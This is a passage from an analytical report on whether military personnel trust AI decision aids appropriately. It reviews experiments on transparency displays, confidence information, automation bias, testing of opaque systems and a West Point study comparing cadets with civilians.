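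| Display | Correct plans accepted | Wrong plans rejected | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 76% | 55% | 68% |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% | 80% |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% |

The first row is inferred from the improvements that Bhaskara reports, and the last column combines the two rates, weighted for five correct plans and three wrong ones. An operator who accepted every first choice would have been right 62.5 per cent of the time. Operators did better than that even with the most basic display, and much better with the fullest one.

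Showing reasons led people to accept correct plans and reject wrong ones more often. Adding uncertainty information hardly changed how often they accepted correct plans, but it raised their rejection of wrong ones by another 14 percentage points. Bhaskara suggests that the uncertainty information encouraged operators to question the recommendation.

Mercado and colleagues found that transparency did not increase response time or workload, whereas earlier research had found that it increased both. Participants rated their trust in the agent at several stages of its work. They trusted its suggestions more with the fullest display than with the plan alone, but their trust in how it analysed information stayed about the same.

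The agent was equally accurate throughout, so this rise in trust is not in itself evidence of calibration, though participants may have had good reason to depend more on an agent whose mistakes they could spot. Their choices are much better evidence than their ratings that their trust was well placed.

Two features of the experiment made transparency more likely to help. First, the supporting information on the display was always accurate, even when the plan was wrong. Second, the agent's mistakes came from facts missing from its calculations, which participants could notice by comparing its reasons with the messages. An analyst checking a label on a blurred image may have no second source to compare it with.

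The agent was also much less accurate than the 90-per-cent tool in the earlier worked example. If people accepted and rejected that tool's advice at the same rates as in the table, they would be right about 74, 85 and 88 per cent of the time with the three displays. Even with the most transparent display, they would be right slightly less often than if they accepted all the advice. People would probably override a better tool less often, so these figures are not a forecast. But they show that a display can greatly improve human review without making it more accurate than accepting all the tool's advice.

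### Where more detail did not help

Bhaskara reviews four other experiments, by Wright and colleagues (2015 and 2016), Selkowitz and colleagues (2016) and Stowers and colleagues (2016). Their results are less encouraging overall.

In the most informative experiment, by Wright and colleagues in 2016, participants guided a convoy of manned and unmanned vehicles through a simulated city while answering messages and watching for threats. An agent sometimes recommended changing the route. One version of the agent gave no reason, a second gave a reason, such as dense fog in the area, and a third also showed how old that information was.

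Giving a reason led participants to accept fewer wrong recommendations, but adding the age of the report undid most of that improvement. Wright and colleagues thought the extra detail had created ambiguity. This seems plausible, because someone told that a report of fog is an hour old still has to work out whether the fog has lifted.

Trust was lowest with the version that gave only a reason, even though people accepted the fewest wrong recommendations with it, and highest with the version that added the report's age. The pattern was weak (p = .046 for the curve, with no significant overall difference), but a designer who picked the display with the highest trust ratings would have picked one with which people accepted more wrong recommendations.

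Here is how the five experiments compare. A dash means that Bhaskara reports no result.

| Experiment and task | Decisions | Trust | Response time | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercado and colleagues: choose a plan for unmanned vehicles | Reasons improved correct use and correct rejection; uncertainty further improved correct rejection | Higher with the fullest display | No change | No change |
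| Wright and colleagues, 2016: accept or reject convoy routes | A reason cut wrong acceptances; more detail did not | Lowest with a reason alone | No change | No change |
| Selkowitz and colleagues: monitor a robot squad member | — | Higher with predicted results; no clear gain once uncertainty was added | — | No change |
| Wright and colleagues, 2015: choose routes for a team of soldiers | No effect on most resources; fuel use lowest with reasons | — | Slower in one of two experiments | — |
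| Stowers and colleagues: choose a plan for unmanned vehicles | Correct use highest with everything shown, but significance not reported | — | — | — |

Selkowitz and colleagues also tested how well participants understood the robot's situation. Understanding was best when the display included predicted results, and adding uncertainty brought no further benefit. In Mercado and colleagues' experiment, however, uncertainty information was the most useful addition. Their display showed uncertainty in words as well as pictures, while Selkowitz and colleagues used half-transparent blocks and shaded areas on a map.

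The Army team is more positive about its own research. Chen, Barnes and colleagues write that in their studies of the robot squad member and the vehicle planner, performance "consistently" improved as agents became more transparent. Bhaskara's view that the findings are not clear-cut seems to fit the evidence better, given the fuel and convoy results. Chen was also an author of at least four of the five experiments, so they are not five independent tests.

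### When the displayed confidence is wrong

In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when information about an AI's reliability is sometimes misleading. The US Army Research Office funded the study, but the 272 participants were American civilians recruited online, and their task was not military. They read a short profile of a person and judged whether that person earned more than $80,000 a year.

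One group worked without the AI. The other four saw an AI's answers, which were right in 32 of the 40 cases. Of these four groups, one saw only the answers, one was also told that the AI was 80 per cent accurate overall, and one saw the answers with the AI's confidence in each. The last group saw how accurate the AI was for similar people, which is a simple way of disclosing its strengths and weaknesses. The researchers produced this last figure by training a second model to find the kinds of case the AI got wrong.

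They then chose the AI's eight wrong answers so that in four of them, the confidence and the similar-case accuracy were both below 80 per cent, which gave users fair warning. In the other four, both were above 80 per cent, so the display made a wrong answer look safe.

The table compares each group's odds of following the AI with those of people who saw only its answer. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If half the people who saw only the answer followed it, an odds ratio of 2.79 would mean that about 74 per cent of the other group did.

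| Shown beside the AI's answer | Average score | Odds of following a correct answer | Odds when a wrong answer looked safe | Odds when a wrong answer looked doubtful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 79.0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Overall accuracy | 79.6% | 1.32 | 1.31 (not significant) | 1.38 (not significant) |
| Confidence in this answer | 82.5% | 2.06 | 2.79 | 0.61 |
| Accuracy for similar people | 81.5% | 2.23 | 1.88 | 0.55 |

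People used the case-by-case figures. They followed correct answers more often, and wrong answers less often when the display made them look doubtful. But they were much more likely to follow a wrong answer when the display made it look safe. Across all eight wrong answers, these two effects roughly cancelled out, and neither group followed bad advice significantly less often than people who saw only the answer.

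The practical gain was small. The best group got 33 of 40 right, one more than the AI by itself. The people who saw only the AI's answer, and those who also saw its overall accuracy, would have done very slightly better by accepting every answer it gave. The group without an AI scored 78 per cent, but the researchers recruited it separately, so that comparison is weaker than the others.

The experiment by Behzad and colleagues doesn't establish their conclusion that accuracy for similar cases calibrates trust slightly better than confidence does, because the difference between the two was not significant. Participants' ratings of their trust and understanding also didn't differ between groups, although their behaviour did.

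These participants were also helped by learning after every decision whether they had been right. Military users often lack this feedback, and analysts may never learn whether the software identified a vehicle correctly. Military systems are also likely to make some errors with high confidence. A good decoy looks just like a real launcher, so a recognition tool may not flag it as doubtful.

### Trusting a machine that agrees

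An explanation is harder to judge when experts disagree about the right answer. In *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025) studied such decisions for In the Moment, a programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. The programme seeks AI that could make decisions such as battlefield triage without a human in the loop, and studies whether people delegate more readily to an AI that decides as they would.

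The study was a pilot with 263 civilians, 218 from Reddit and 45 from Amazon's MTurk marketplace, none with medical or triage training. Each read scenarios and chose which of two casualties to treat. They then saw a "synthetic decision-maker" make the same choice or the opposite one in similar scenarios, and rated their trust in it. Some could click a button to open an explanation, some saw it automatically and some got none.

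Participants trusted the machine more when it had made the same choice as they had, with 1.87 times the odds of giving a higher trust rating (p = .02). For example, if half of those who disagreed with the machine gave at least a certain rating, about 65 per cent of those who agreed would do so.

It is uncertain whether leaving out an explanation reduces trust. Participants who got no explanation had 0.64 times the odds of giving a higher trust rating, compared with those who could click for one (p = .10). Based on the standard error, the plausible range is about 0.38 to 1.08, which includes both a large loss of trust and no loss. Showing the explanation automatically rather than behind a button made no detectable difference (p = .82).

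Smith and colleagues' statistics don't support their claim that explanations had the most effect on people who already agreed with the AI. The two terms that test for this pattern were far from significant (p = .89 and p = .36), and the estimated effect was larger among people who disagreed. Having no explanation multiplied the odds of a higher rating by 0.64 among people who disagreed with the AI, but by about 0.90 among those who agreed.

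Part of the agreement effect may come from the questionnaire, which covered the machine's fit with the participant's own approach as well as its trustworthiness. Participants who had just seen the machine choose as they did would naturally score it higher on fit. The scenarios also had no right answers, so the experiment can't show whether anyone's trust was justified.

When a question has a right answer, an operator's agreement with a tool can be a good reason to trust the tool. If an operator is right 75 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated to those of the 90-per-cent tool from the earlier example, the tool's answer to a yes-or-no question is right about 96 per cent of the time when the two agree, but only 75 per cent of the time when they differ.

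Agreement between an analyst and the software adds no evidence when the same thing misleads both. If a tarpaulin makes a farm truck look like a launcher to both of them, the analyst will still feel surer. An explanation that points to the launcher-like outline would increase that confidence, again without adding evidence. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, describe the general danger, which psychologists call confirmation bias. People who are confident in their own judgment and know little about how AI works may rely too much on a model that reinforces their beliefs and too little on one that could correct them.

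### Why explanations often fail to stop over-reliance

Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 studies of automation bias and over-reliance, published between 2015 and April 2025, with a total of 19,774 participants. Most were civilian studies in fields such as healthcare and psychology. Explanations often made users more accepting of a system but were often not enough to make decisions more accurate or reduce automation bias.

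Both highly technical and very simple explanations could strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who knew little about AI. A technical explanation may impress someone who can't evaluate it, while a simple one may leave out the detail that would have revealed a mistake.

The review is a limited guide to how often explanations fail. Romeo and Conti left out conference papers, as well as studies of trust calibration that did not address automation bias. Because they were looking for cases of over-reliance, they were likely to find them.

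Whether explanations help depends on what is measured. In *The effects of explanations on automation bias*, Vered, Livni and colleagues tested people on a game called Coloured Trails and on a mock radiology exercise. People who got explanations were no less prone to automation bias, and sometimes more so, but they worked faster and were often more accurate. If an explanation leads people to accept more of a system's advice, and most of that advice is right, their overall score can rise even as they accept more of its mistakes. For a targeting cell, those extra mistakes might matter more than the higher overall score.

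Evidence is mixed on whether reading explanations slows people down when time is short. Participants took longer at each checkpoint in one of the soldier-routing experiments, but there was no delay in the planner and convoy experiments, and Vered and colleagues found that people finished sooner. These results don't show what would happen in a command post under attack. In 2017 Bhaskara was still asking for research on whether time pressure or extra work would cancel the benefits of transparency.

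### Displays that make people check

Romeo and Conti conclude that the most promising remedy is to get users to do some checking themselves. In the studies they reviewed, people who put more effort into verification were less complacent about wrong advice. Earlier research also suggests that people trust a system too much when its output is hard to verify. Designers therefore have to make checking easy enough and give people a reason to do it. The button in the triage study did neither, since it opened the machine's explanation of its choice and gave participants nothing to compare it with.

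In the supply truck example, a display could explain only that the planner rejected the southern road because of the bridge. A better display might also state that the choice depends on the bridge's condition, open the latest engineers' report beside the map and prompt the operator to confirm the weight limit before accepting the route. The operator would then rely partly on the engineers' report instead of only on the planner.

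Chen and colleagues describe several features that could serve the same purpose. In the robot squad member's display, icons mark information that the robot lacks, such as signal strength along a route, so that a person can supply it. Other planning tools let operators compare several solutions in a "what if" mode. An operator could use this mode to see what happens if the bridge is sound, rather than accept the planner's assumption.

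They also suggest colouring each source behind a plan green for reliable, yellow for partly reliable or red for poor. They describe an experiment by Rovira and colleagues in which people with such colour coding lost less performance under heavy demands than people without it. Colour coding may handle old information better than the convoy display, which gave the age of a report and left people to work out what it meant.

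Colours have the same weakness as the confidence figures in the income experiment, though. If the system marks a bad source green, it discourages the operator from checking that source. A prompt to consult the engineers' report is safer in this respect, because the report can contradict the planner.

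## Can personnel rightly trust a system they cannot see into?

Personnel can rightly trust a system they cannot see into, but only for tasks and conditions in which someone has tested the current version and told them the results. Many recognition tools and language models are black boxes. The experiments on explanations showed that they don't reliably solve this problem, so trust needs another basis, which could be the user's own experience with the system or other people's tests of it.

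### The case against trusting a black box

One objection is that users of an opaque system can't foresee its failures. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives the example of a driverless vehicle that stops whenever it detects a certain shade of red, whatever the object's shape. The vehicle would pass any test that used ordinary stop signs, but it would also stop for a red barn. Engineers may not find the fault by reading the code, because the patterns the software uses also depend on its training data.

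Another objection is that investigators can't reconstruct what went wrong. Suppose targeting software labels a school bus a missile launcher and an officer approves the strike. Investigators can recover the image, the label and the officer's name. But if they don't know what in the image produced the label, they can't tell whether the software will mislabel every bus or only buses parked beside a certain kind of shed. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, considers black boxes especially troublesome for armed forces, which need to follow a chain of decisions both during an operation and afterwards.

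Despite these serious problems, trust in the software can still be warranted. To avoid failures, users need to know the conditions under which the software fails, and tests can reveal these even if nobody knows why it fails. Investigators can also remove the shed or repaint the bus in copies of the image, then run the software on them to see when the label changes, but only if the unit kept the image and the exact version of the software.

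Wood adds that people are opaque too, and soldiers trust one another without seeing into each other's minds. That is true, but soldiers already know a lot about people before they meet a new comrade. That knowledge lets them imagine the mistakes a tired sentry might make, but it wouldn't lead anyone to guess that a vehicle stops for a shade of red.

### Knowing what it will do and knowing why

In *Trust but Verify*, Roff and Danks (2018) distinguish trust based on a system's predictability from trust based on knowing another's values, beliefs and dispositions. In undated slides titled *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, they call these "thin" and "thick" trust. Thin trust is enough for a rifle, because a soldier only has to know what it will do in familiar conditions. Soldiers need thick trust in one another, because battles change quickly and no training covers every situation.

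Mission command, which many Western forces use, depends on thick trust. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) describes mission command as a practice in which leaders state their intent, the risk they will accept and the outcome they want, then leave subordinates to decide how to act. If a lieutenant finds a bridge gone, the commander can trust him to choose another crossing because she knows what he is trying to achieve and what he would refuse to do.

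Neither kind of trust fits the weapons that concern Roff and Danks, which choose and attack targets without an operator and can make their own plans. In Increment's interview *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?*, Danks imagines ordering a robot to clear a room of hostile forces. The person giving the order doesn't know how the robot will move or whom it will treat as hostile, so thin trust fails. Thick trust fails too, since that person is unlikely to know the robot's reasons, if it has any. Roff and Danks conclude that more autonomy means less trust, at least for the near future.

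Their conclusion applies less to tools that only advise. A program that labels vehicles repeats one task, and thin trust in it can be enough while conditions stay familiar. A planning agent that must respond to a situation nobody foresaw is more like the lieutenant.

The two kinds of trust also make different demands on training and procurement. For thin trust, the buyer has to specify the conditions of use and test the system in them, and users have to learn its limits. Thick trust requires much more, and Roff and Danks argue that current practices prevent it. Their slides propose three changes, perhaps all needed together:

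- a specialist soldier who handles the system, as others handle military animals
- training with the whole unit, in boot camp or on low-stakes missions
- a new way of developing and buying weapons, so that everyone understands them and their uses

These changes would probably take a lot of soldiers' time. Soldiers would have to work with a system before it was finished, and a unit whose members move on every few years would have to keep starting again.

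Software also probably has no values for a soldier to know. In the interview, Danks asks only for an understanding of what the system prioritises and which actions it can take. Engineers could study a route planner's priorities by giving it many choices between a short road through a village and a long road around it, but they would be inferring those priorities from past behaviour. Thick trust in a machine may therefore be thin trust extended to untested cases.

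Barrett-Taylor and Byrne, in *A Relational Approach to Trust-Building*, argue that trust in a machine is trust in the people behind it. They point out that a parachutist relies on her parachute because she trusts the people who made, packed and maintained it. Similarly, an operator who can't inspect a model may have good reason to trust the people who tested it, but only to the extent that they tested it well.

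### Can a soldier handle AI like a dog?

Wood develops the handler idea furthest. A military dog is opaque and may disobey, but its handler learns to trust it by working with it. Wood thinks this trust depends more on familiarity than on transparency or technical knowledge. Pet owners often trust their animals more than an animal psychologist would, even though the psychologist knows more about why animals behave as they do.

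In his "humans-as-handlers" approach, soldiers join the system while it is still in training. They learn what data it uses, watch its mistakes and try to trick or break it. In the field, they decide whether to "take off the leash", and they must halt a strike if they think the system would endanger too many civilians. Afterwards they help technicians find faults and have a say in any retraining. The handler is responsible for what the system does, as a dog's handler is responsible if the dog bites someone.

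Much of this is good advice even for someone who dislikes the analogy. An operator who has spent a month trying to fool a recognition tool will know more about its weaknesses than one who has watched the vendor's demonstration. But Wood calls his account a sketch and says that only research on real teams can settle some of the questions it raises, such as whether explanations would improve or weaken a handler's intuitions.

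The pet-owner example also supports Wood's argument less than it seems to. He concedes in a footnote that owners are not always good at predicting their animals' behaviour, and that prediction takes at least some technical knowledge. If so, familiarity can increase trust without making that trust more justified.

The analogy is harder to apply in new conditions. A dog that is afraid of a strange place usually shows it, and a good handler notices. Wood accepts that AI fails for other reasons, such as programming errors, poor training data and electronic warfare, so a handler must look for different cues, and sometimes there may be none. For example, a recognition tool can label a vehicle in unfamiliar terrain as confidently as it did in training.

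Wood answers that experienced handlers know they can't be sure how a system will behave somewhere new. This is a sensible reason to hold back, but the handler has to recognise that the conditions are new. Snow is easy to notice, but a slight change in how a replacement camera compresses images is hard to notice and might affect the software more. Danks says that AI systems are often reliable in one setting but poor at detecting that the setting has changed.

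The analogy with dogs fits software updates even less well, because an update can suddenly replace the model that a handler has spent months learning about, while a dog doesn't change overnight. Wood would involve handlers in retraining, but he doesn't say how much of their familiarity would remain afterward. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends frequent, rapid updates, which may fix faults sooner but would give handlers less time with each version.

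Copies of one model can also fail together, as Wood acknowledges. If each of ten dogs has a one-in-twenty chance of misbehaving on a given day, for unrelated reasons, all ten will almost never misbehave on the same day. But if ten drones each have the same chance of failing and run the same model in the same conditions, all ten could fail together on one day in twenty.

Copying also has an advantage that Wood doesn't discuss. Testers can run the same version of a model thousands of times and combine the records of every unit that uses it, which nobody can do with a dog. Armed forces can therefore have better evidence about software than any one handler's instinct provides.

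Wood also warns that handlers can grow too attached to their machines. He cites a report of a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot. The soldier may have judged the robot's abilities accurately and still valued it too highly.

Making the handler responsible gives investigators somebody to question about the school bus, but it doesn't explain why the software mislabelled it. It is also unfair to blame a handler for a failure nobody could have foreseen. It is fairer to ask whether the handler used the system outside its known limits, but investigators can answer that only if somebody has already found and recorded those limits.

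### What tests have to show

The Department of Defense guidebook distinguishes trust, which varies from person to person, from trustworthiness, which testers can measure more objectively. It says good testing reveals when a system works, when it doesn't and when nobody can be sure. The guidebook covers autonomous systems that act physically and excludes software that only helps people decide, such as Maven. The same principles apply to that software, though, because it can be just as opaque.

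Users need error rates for each condition, because an average can hide a weakness. Here are invented results for a tool that recognises vehicles.

| Where the vehicle was | Test images | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open desert | 80 | 76 | 95% |
| Under trees | 20 | 14 | 70% |
| All images | 100 | 90 | 90% |

If a unit takes this tool to a region where 80 per cent of vehicles are under trees, the tool's accuracy will fall to about 75 per cent, although the software hasn't changed. The figure for trees is uncertain because it comes from only 20 images. The true error rate there could plausibly be between 12 and 54 per cent.

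Tests must also measure false alarms and misses separately. Suppose 10 of 1,000 vehicles are launchers, and a tool finds 9 of them but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 990. It classifies about 95 per cent of the vehicles correctly, close to the level that one officer in Lushenko's survey wanted for strikes without a human. Yet about 50 of its 59 alerts, or 85 per cent, are false alarms.

Testers can't try a system in every situation it may face. If it completes 300 trials without an error, they can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate is below 1 per cent, but only in conditions like those of the trials. The guidebook estimates that an autonomous system could meet billions or trillions of combinations of weather, terrain, traffic and threats. Testers therefore have to sample these combinations and look for the conditions in which the system stops performing safely, and rare failures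 may still appear only after the system is fielded.

Systems must also cope with bad data, including data from failed sensors and deliberate deception. Danks mentions that a few pieces of tape can make a driverless car's software mistake a stop sign for a speed-limit sign. An ordinary error rate is a poor measure of this danger. If a tool fails on 1 per cent of randomly chosen images, an enemy who discovers what those images have in common can make its vehicles look like them. The guidebook recommends tests in which a simulated adversary attacks the system, but notes that testers' assumptions about the enemy may be wrong.

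People can find some hazards without looking inside the model. The guidebook describes a team that examined an uncrewed aircraft flown by a neural network, after the mandatory safety reviews but before the flight test. The team mapped how commands and feedback passed between people, software and aircraft, and asked what would happen if a command came too late or not at all. It found 50 safety-critical issues that the reviews had missed, including unclear handovers between human and software. These findings led to 49 changes in the test procedures.

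Testers also have to repeat their work when the system changes. According to the guidebook, traditional US procurement assumes that a system stays the same in service. Software that learns in the field breaks this assumption most clearly. Its performance can gradually worsen, or it can lose its training for rare but important situations, so a test result describes it only as it was when tested.

A new use calls for new tests even if the software stays the same. American crews worked out how to hit moving vehicles with a laser-guided bomb designed for static targets. If the weapon were autonomous, testers would probably have to prove that such an adaptation works, according to the guidebook. British rules from 2024 also require assessment throughout an AI system's life, according to *What does “trust” mean in relation to AI systems?*, a defence training card.

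Certifying systems task by task seems the most useful way to give users all this information. Testers would approve a system for some tasks but not others, much as soldiers qualify on one weapon at a time. An operator could then trust a drone to follow a road but not to identify a vehicle under trees.

### The study of 114 soldiers

Testing a system doesn't show whether soldiers' trust in it matches the test results. The Pentagon's research and engineering office and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute launched the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE) in 2023, partly to work on this problem. At the time, there were no established standards for measuring calibrated trust in AI, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *SEI and DoD Center to Ensure Trustworthiness in AI Systems*.

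*Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes an Army laboratory's study of 114 soldiers, most of them infantry. The study covered six events, which used armed drones, armed four-legged robots and planning software.

| Event | Soldiers | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise | 13 | Planned two attacks with no robots, then with the robots expected in 2030 and 2040 |
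| Drone demonstration | 10 | Watched four types of drone, handled them and heard how they fail |
| Virtual experiment | 26 | Used an armed drone and an armed robot in a simulation |
| Force-on-force exercise | 18 | Fought mock battles over three weeks; 11 of them trained with and used an armed drone |
| Engineering event | 23 | Used a four-legged robot and AI planning software in platoon exercises |
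| Live fire | 24 | 18 dropped training rounds from drones; 6 trained with an armed robot |

The researchers wrote their own questionnaire because existing ones came mainly from civilians or from young personnel with little operational experience. They asked soldiers to choose between AI and a "battle buddy" for jobs such as providing covering fire, guarding a flank and avoiding friendly fire. At most events, soldiers answered questions more than once, for example before and after training. The researchers also recorded them at work with body cameras and microphones.

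The questionnaire did not work as planned. A factor analysis looks for groups of questions whose answers rise and fall together. The researchers ran one on data from the virtual experiment, the mock battles and the engineering event, and found four groups. Three concerned whether the device worked and followed the plan, how dangerous it was, and how it compared with a soldier. The fourth made little sense, because questions that expressed trust counted against it. Mezzacappa and colleagues concluded that this version of the questionnaire may not measure trust clearly, partly because some questions were confusing or asked two things at once.

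Questions about whether the device worked separated from those comparing it with a soldier, which resembles Roff and Danks's distinction between thin and thick trust. But the questionnaire was flawed and at most 67 soldiers answered it, so the result is weak support for the distinction.

The virtual experiment was meant to show how trust varied with a weapon's level of autonomy, and it measured both what soldiers said and how much they relied on the weapons. Mezzacappa and colleagues were still processing the data, so they report no results from this experiment and no trust scores from the other events. The study therefore doesn't show whether these soldiers trusted the weapons too much or too little.

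The live-fire event had the most promising design. The 18 drone operators were in three groups, whose drones had different levels of success. If their trust was well calibrated, it should have fallen furthest in the group that saw the most failures. Some equipment failures were not part of the design. The event ended when all three drones had broken, and a malfunction kept two of the six soldiers with the armed robot from finishing their practice.

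Mezzacappa and colleagues left the full analysis to be done with future funding. In April 2025 the centre also produced a guidebook on developing and testing lethal autonomous weapons that use machine learning (research log *CaTE guidebook publication details and scope*, 2026). It is unclear whether the centre is still active in late 2026.

### Fewer people to check the tests

The Pentagon has shrunk the office that oversees operational testing, which checks whether weapons are ready for use in the field. In May 2025 the defense secretary ordered the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, to shed staff and any functions the law did not require. The civilian posts listed in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a review by Congress's audit agency, GAO, add up to 89 in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 by January 2026. The office oversaw 265 programmes in 2024 and 173 in 2025.

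GAO found that the changes streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, or programmes outside their expertise, and that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. They also lost access to test data for about two months when work on a support contract stopped.

Fast-track programmes are a particular gap in oversight. In a critical letter to the defense secretary, lawmakers quote GAO's finding that the office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 fast-track programmes in February 2026 (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). Some of the office's staff fear that the services could use the fast track to avoid certain tests.

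GAO reviewed one office and didn't examine AI separately. The cuts don't make any system less reliable, and developers and the individual services may still thoroughly test programmes that have left the office's list. But an operator who can't see into a system depends on other people to find its faults, and independent testers have less reason than a vendor or programme manager to overlook them. The lawmakers also say that by 31 July 2026 the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website, where anyone could once read its findings on major weapons.

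## Do military users follow AI advice when they should?

In the best comparison available, West Point cadets followed an AI's wrong advice less than half as often as civilians of similar age and education. It is harder to say whether cadets accept good advice when they should, because the researchers seem to have counted many people who already agreed with the AI as rejecting its advice. It is also unclear whether the cadets' training explains their advantage.

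### Does knowing about AI help?

The West Point study repeated an experiment first run on the general public. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) tested 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries. Participants decided whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. They then read the opinion of an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

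Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew nothing about AI to be wary of it, people who knew a little to rely on it too much, and people who knew a lot to use it sensibly. This is a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their understanding of a subject. To test this prediction, they combined each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it into a score from 0 to 1.

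As expected, the predicted chance that a person would switch answers after AI advice rose from 20 per cent at the lowest score to 25 per cent in the middle, then fell to 16 per cent at the highest. For familiarity alone, the figures were 19, 29 and 22 per cent.

The fall at the top is less certain than it looks, because Horowitz and Kahn's published coefficients give 16 per cent only for a perfect score of 1, and nobody scored above 0.86. At 0.86 they give about 19 per cent, close to the rate for people with no background in AI.

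The curve also doesn't show who used the advice well. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) calls this kind of measure a "switch fraction" and distinguishes it from appropriate reliance, which means taking helpful advice and ignoring unhelpful advice. Horowitz and Kahn counted every switch, whether the advice was right or wrong. The AI may have caused more mistakes for people in the middle of the curve, or it may have corrected more of their mistakes.

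A smaller result is better evidence that knowledge of AI helps. Among people who had done badly during practice, Horowitz and Kahn compared how often switching answers fixed a mistake and how often it spoiled a right answer. About half the switches made by people with little AI background were improvements, compared with nearly 70 per cent of those made by people with the most. But people who know a lot about AI probably differ from other people in many ways, so this doesn't show that teaching someone about AI would have the same effect.

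### The West Point experiment

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy, 45 per cent of the 529 invited. All were taking a compulsory international relations course and received a tiny amount of course credit for taking part. The comparison group was 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

The test had five steps:

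1. **Practice.** Participants identified five aircraft by the taper of the wing, the shape of its tip and the shape of the tail. They had no time limit and learned at once whether they were right.
2. **First answer.** They then identified ten more aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In the five easier rounds they could still see enough to work out the answer. In the five harder rounds one of the three features was completely hidden.
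3. **Advice.** An AI or a human analyst called the aircraft friendly or enemy. In about one round in nine there was no advice.
4. **Testing history.** The adviser had either "undergone extensive testing and training" for these conditions or was still being tested and trained.
5. **Final answer.** Participants saw their first answer again and either kept it or changed it.

The survey software decided at random whether the advice was right, so the AI was right only about half the time. The well-tested adviser was wrong as often as the other one.

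Kahn and colleagues used only the easier rounds to measure errors, since participants couldn't check the advice in the harder ones.

| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| "Automation bias": switched to the AI's wrong answer | 3.9% of rounds | 9.0% of rounds |
| "Algorithm aversion": did not switch when the AI was right | 44.4% of rounds | 45.1% of rounds |
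| Modelled chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The modelled figures adjust for age, sex, practice score, beliefs about AI and background in AI. Their margins of error run from 4.4 to 12.1 per cent for the cadets and from 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for the public, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Still, the cadets' 3.9 per cent reflects only 20 mistakes.

### What the percentages leave out

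The first two rates in the table for following wrong advice are low partly because they include rounds in which the AI was right. Kahn and colleagues divide by 516 rounds for the cadets and 1,592 for the public. Those totals are close to the 524 and 1,560 or so rounds we would expect if they counted all AI advice, right or wrong, since each person had five easier rounds and the adviser was an AI in four of the nine versions of a round.

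Participants could follow wrong advice only in the half of the rounds in which the AI was wrong. In those rounds, the cadets made 20 errors in about 258 rounds (7.8 per cent) and the public made 143 in about 796 (18 per cent). These rates are almost the same as the modelled rates, which also use only rounds with wrong advice.

Even these figures include people the AI could not have misled because their first answer was already wrong. The test had only two possible answers, so wrong advice agreed with them. If first answers were as accurate as practice answers, the AI misled cadets in about 10 per cent of the rounds where it could have, and the public in about 35 per cent. These estimates are rough because the practice rounds had no time limit, but they suggest that the headline rates understate the cadets' advantage.

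The figures for algorithm aversion have a more serious problem, which is that they appear to include cases where cadets accepted good advice. Suppose a cadet correctly says "enemy", the AI agrees, and the cadet keeps the answer. The totals suggest that Kahn and colleagues counted this as aversion because the cadet did not switch. If they had counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the cadet's first answer, they would have found about half as many cases of aversion.

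The AI was right in about 258 of the cadets' rounds, and Kahn and colleagues record aversion in 229 of them. If the cadets' first answers were right 77 per cent of the time, they already agreed with the AI in about 200 of those 229. By the same estimate, members of the public already agreed with the AI in about 410 of their 718 aversion cases.

That leaves perhaps 30 real refusals by cadets out of about 60 chances. This rate is too uncertain to compare with the public's. If the AI had been right in 20 more or 20 fewer of the cadets' rounds, their refusal rate could be anywhere from about a quarter to more than four-fifths.

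Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets and civilians were about equally averse to algorithms, and that both groups were much more prone to aversion than to automation bias. Both conclusions are doubtful. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer, but a person who agrees with the AI shows neither distrust nor that confidence.

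Kahn and colleagues' summary tables and text also give different figures for how often people switched, and the difference is unexplained. In the tables, cadets switched 14 per cent of the time and the public 23 per cent, across all rounds with advice. The text gives 6.5 and 11.6 per cent. The table figures seem more likely to be right, since people in the full nine-country survey also switched 23 per cent of the time. In both sets of figures, cadets switched a little over half as often as the public.

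### Why the cadets cared about testing

Cadets switched in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser was well tested and 4.6 per cent when it was not. These rates come from the text, so the true levels may be higher, but the difference is statistically significant. Members of the public switched about equally often in both cases (11.7 and 11.4 per cent). Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference to either group.

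Kahn and colleagues link this to West Point's teaching, which aims to give cadets "justified confidence" in AI. The academy introduces all cadets to AI and made humans and machines its theme for the 2024–25 academic year. Finnish officers said in a survey that they would rely on AI only if it had been tested enough, and the cadets behaved in much the same way.

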